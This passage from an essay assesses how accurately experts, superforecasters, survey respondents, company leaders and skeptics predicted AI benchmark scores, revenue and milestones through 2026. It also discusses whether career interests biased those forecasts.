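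He chose what to include in his review after he knew the results, a weakness of most such exercises. He also argues for short timelines, so a finding that nearly everyone was too cautious suits him. But LEAP wrote several of the questions before anyone knew the answers, which makes that part of his evidence harder to dismiss.

### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

Not everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people surveyed by AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

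| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

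These forecasts are impressive. The median respondent was almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, while Todd, answering LEAP's question several months later, expected a lower score even for a date one year further on. The respondents may have understood AI better than most of LEAP's panelists. But someone who always expects fast progress will look well informed whenever progress is fast, as the tournament's experts did on AI but not on hydrogen.

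Survey respondents who expected AGI early did no better than the rest, so the survey gives little reason to trust their dates. Respondents as a group also did worse on questions about the world outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. Underestimating revenue by almost half would be surprising if they were merely repeating company hype.

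The forecasters' worst error on a benchmark came partly from misjudging companies' motives. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because the scores would bring unwelcome scrutiny, but companies reported them anyway. Like the students who guessed how many of their peers would give blood for money, these forecasters seem to have expected self-interest to affect behavior more than it did.

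### The mathematics forecast

The largest single miss came from a new round of ESPAI. In December 2024, the median AI researcher forecast that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents had published at top AI venues, so they include the kind of academics Hoskins was writing about.

Less than two years later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for how fluids move. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

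The median date was therefore wrong by about 28 years, but a researcher whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. If she thought the chance was the same every year, she would have given a solution a probability of about 4.5% by the end of 2026 and about 6.7% by the end of 2027. Todd, who is publicly known for expecting fast progress, estimated 7% for the end of 2027, and so was almost as surprised as a typical researcher would have been.

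Pride also doesn't explain this forecast well. Most AI researchers would see a computer solving a famous mathematics problem as a triumph of their field, even if it hurt some mathematicians' pride. Researchers whose own methods competed with scaling could still have resented how it came about. The survey didn't identify them, so it can't show whether they gave later dates than their colleagues.

LEAP's experts did much better a few months later. Murphy and colleagues report that in a survey run from August 18 to September 15, 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Substantial help is an easier standard than a solution, and LEAP's experts were a different group. They had also seen AI reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad that July, so new evidence may explain part of the improvement.

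Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Someone judging the two men by their motives might well have sided with Marcus, since people who made their careers in technology companies have an obvious reason to promote AI. But one correct prediction doesn't make Schmidt a reliable forecaster, and plenty of equally bold predictions have failed.

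Most open problems are still hard for AI. By autumn 2026 it had solved ten of the 49 in a collection that accompanies FrontierMath, five alone and five with people, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). That is about 20%, compared with 94% on FrontierMath problems with known answers. Todd correctly expected a gap of this kind, but he and the researchers misjudged how soon AI would start solving open problems.

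### Could career interests have added to the error?

Superforecasters and the public made the same mistake as the experts, but to a greater degree, so we don't need to invoke career interests. Ordinary caution, misread trends and a speed-up that few people expected are enough to explain the mistake.

This doesn't completely rule out bias among the experts, because they know more about AI than superforecasters do, and that advantage could hide a bias. Suppose superforecasters predict that AI will score 10% on a test, and it goes on to score 40%. The experts' knowledge would lead them to predict 30%, but anxiety about their careers makes them predict 20%. They would still beat the superforecasters, even though bias caused half of their error. To detect that bias, researchers would need to compare the experts with people who know as much about AI but have no personal stake in the answer.

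The tournament's experts may also be the wrong people to test, because someone who spends months on a contest about threats to humanity is probably less inclined than most professors to think that AI is overrated. Superforecasters have interests too, since a wild prediction about AI could damage their reputation for calm judgment. But a critic who blames their mistake on this interest has to explain why the public, with no such reputation to protect, made a similar one.

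### Company leaders and other people with a stake

Company leaders had the clearest financial interest in predicting fast progress, but Todd thinks their error was small. By his reckoning, a reader would have done pretty well by expecting what they predicted in six months to take six to 18 months instead. Inside knowledge may have made up for any bias, or their bias may have pointed in the direction that events took. Either way, their financial interest would have been a poor guide to the size of their error.

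AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher record. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company heads. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was a gold medal at the Olympiad.

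The two assessments differ mainly because late predictions count as wrong in the ledger, while Todd allows an extra year. The ledger also covers the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. But Musk's prediction is hard to call a near miss, because a year after his deadline experts still disagree by decades about when such AI will exist.

A delay that looks small in a six-month forecast could also be large in a longer one. Six to 18 months is one to three times as long as the leaders said. If the same ratio applied to a leader's forecast of AGI in three years, AGI would arrive in three to nine years. We have no particular reason to think the ratio would stay the same, but the example shows that even a fairly good short-term record leaves a lot of room for error about AGI.

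AI 2027 has a similar record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, and the 70–90% range that Todd cites also comes from their group. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's evidence from Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

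Skeptics have forecasting records too. Dan Luu checked those of a widely cited critic of the AI industry in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. This forecast was about a business, not about what AI can do, and one critic can't represent everyone who doubts that AGI is near. But Luu could show that the forecast was wrong without asking why Zitron had made it. He also notes that skeptics often dismiss people who disagree with them as self-interested liars, and discloses that his own stake in AI is small and comes mainly from index funds.

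### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Cautious forecasters have done better on the economy than on benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But AI revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. A skeptic who said in 2025 that AI would score highly on difficult tests without changing most people's jobs has been right so far. If she expects AGI late because of that gap between test scores and usefulness, the benchmark results are only weak evidence against her forecast.

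The records also contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Many of the forecasts that Todd scored depended on whether the speed-up of 2024 would last, so a single guess about that would have made someone look consistently accurate or consistently biased across many questions.

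Forecasters' short-term accuracy may not show whom to trust about the distant future. A US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that keeping score can identify unusually good forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending this method to long-range questions as an open problem. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no relationship to how much danger they predicted by 2100. Superforecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks more than experts did, yet on the LEAP panel their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'.

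One of the tournament's questions about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will strongly favor the experts, who thought it nine times as likely. The opposite result would barely favor the superforecasters, because they gave it a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%. For a reader who had trusted the two groups equally, it should raise the probability that the superforecasters were the better guide from 50% to only about 52%.
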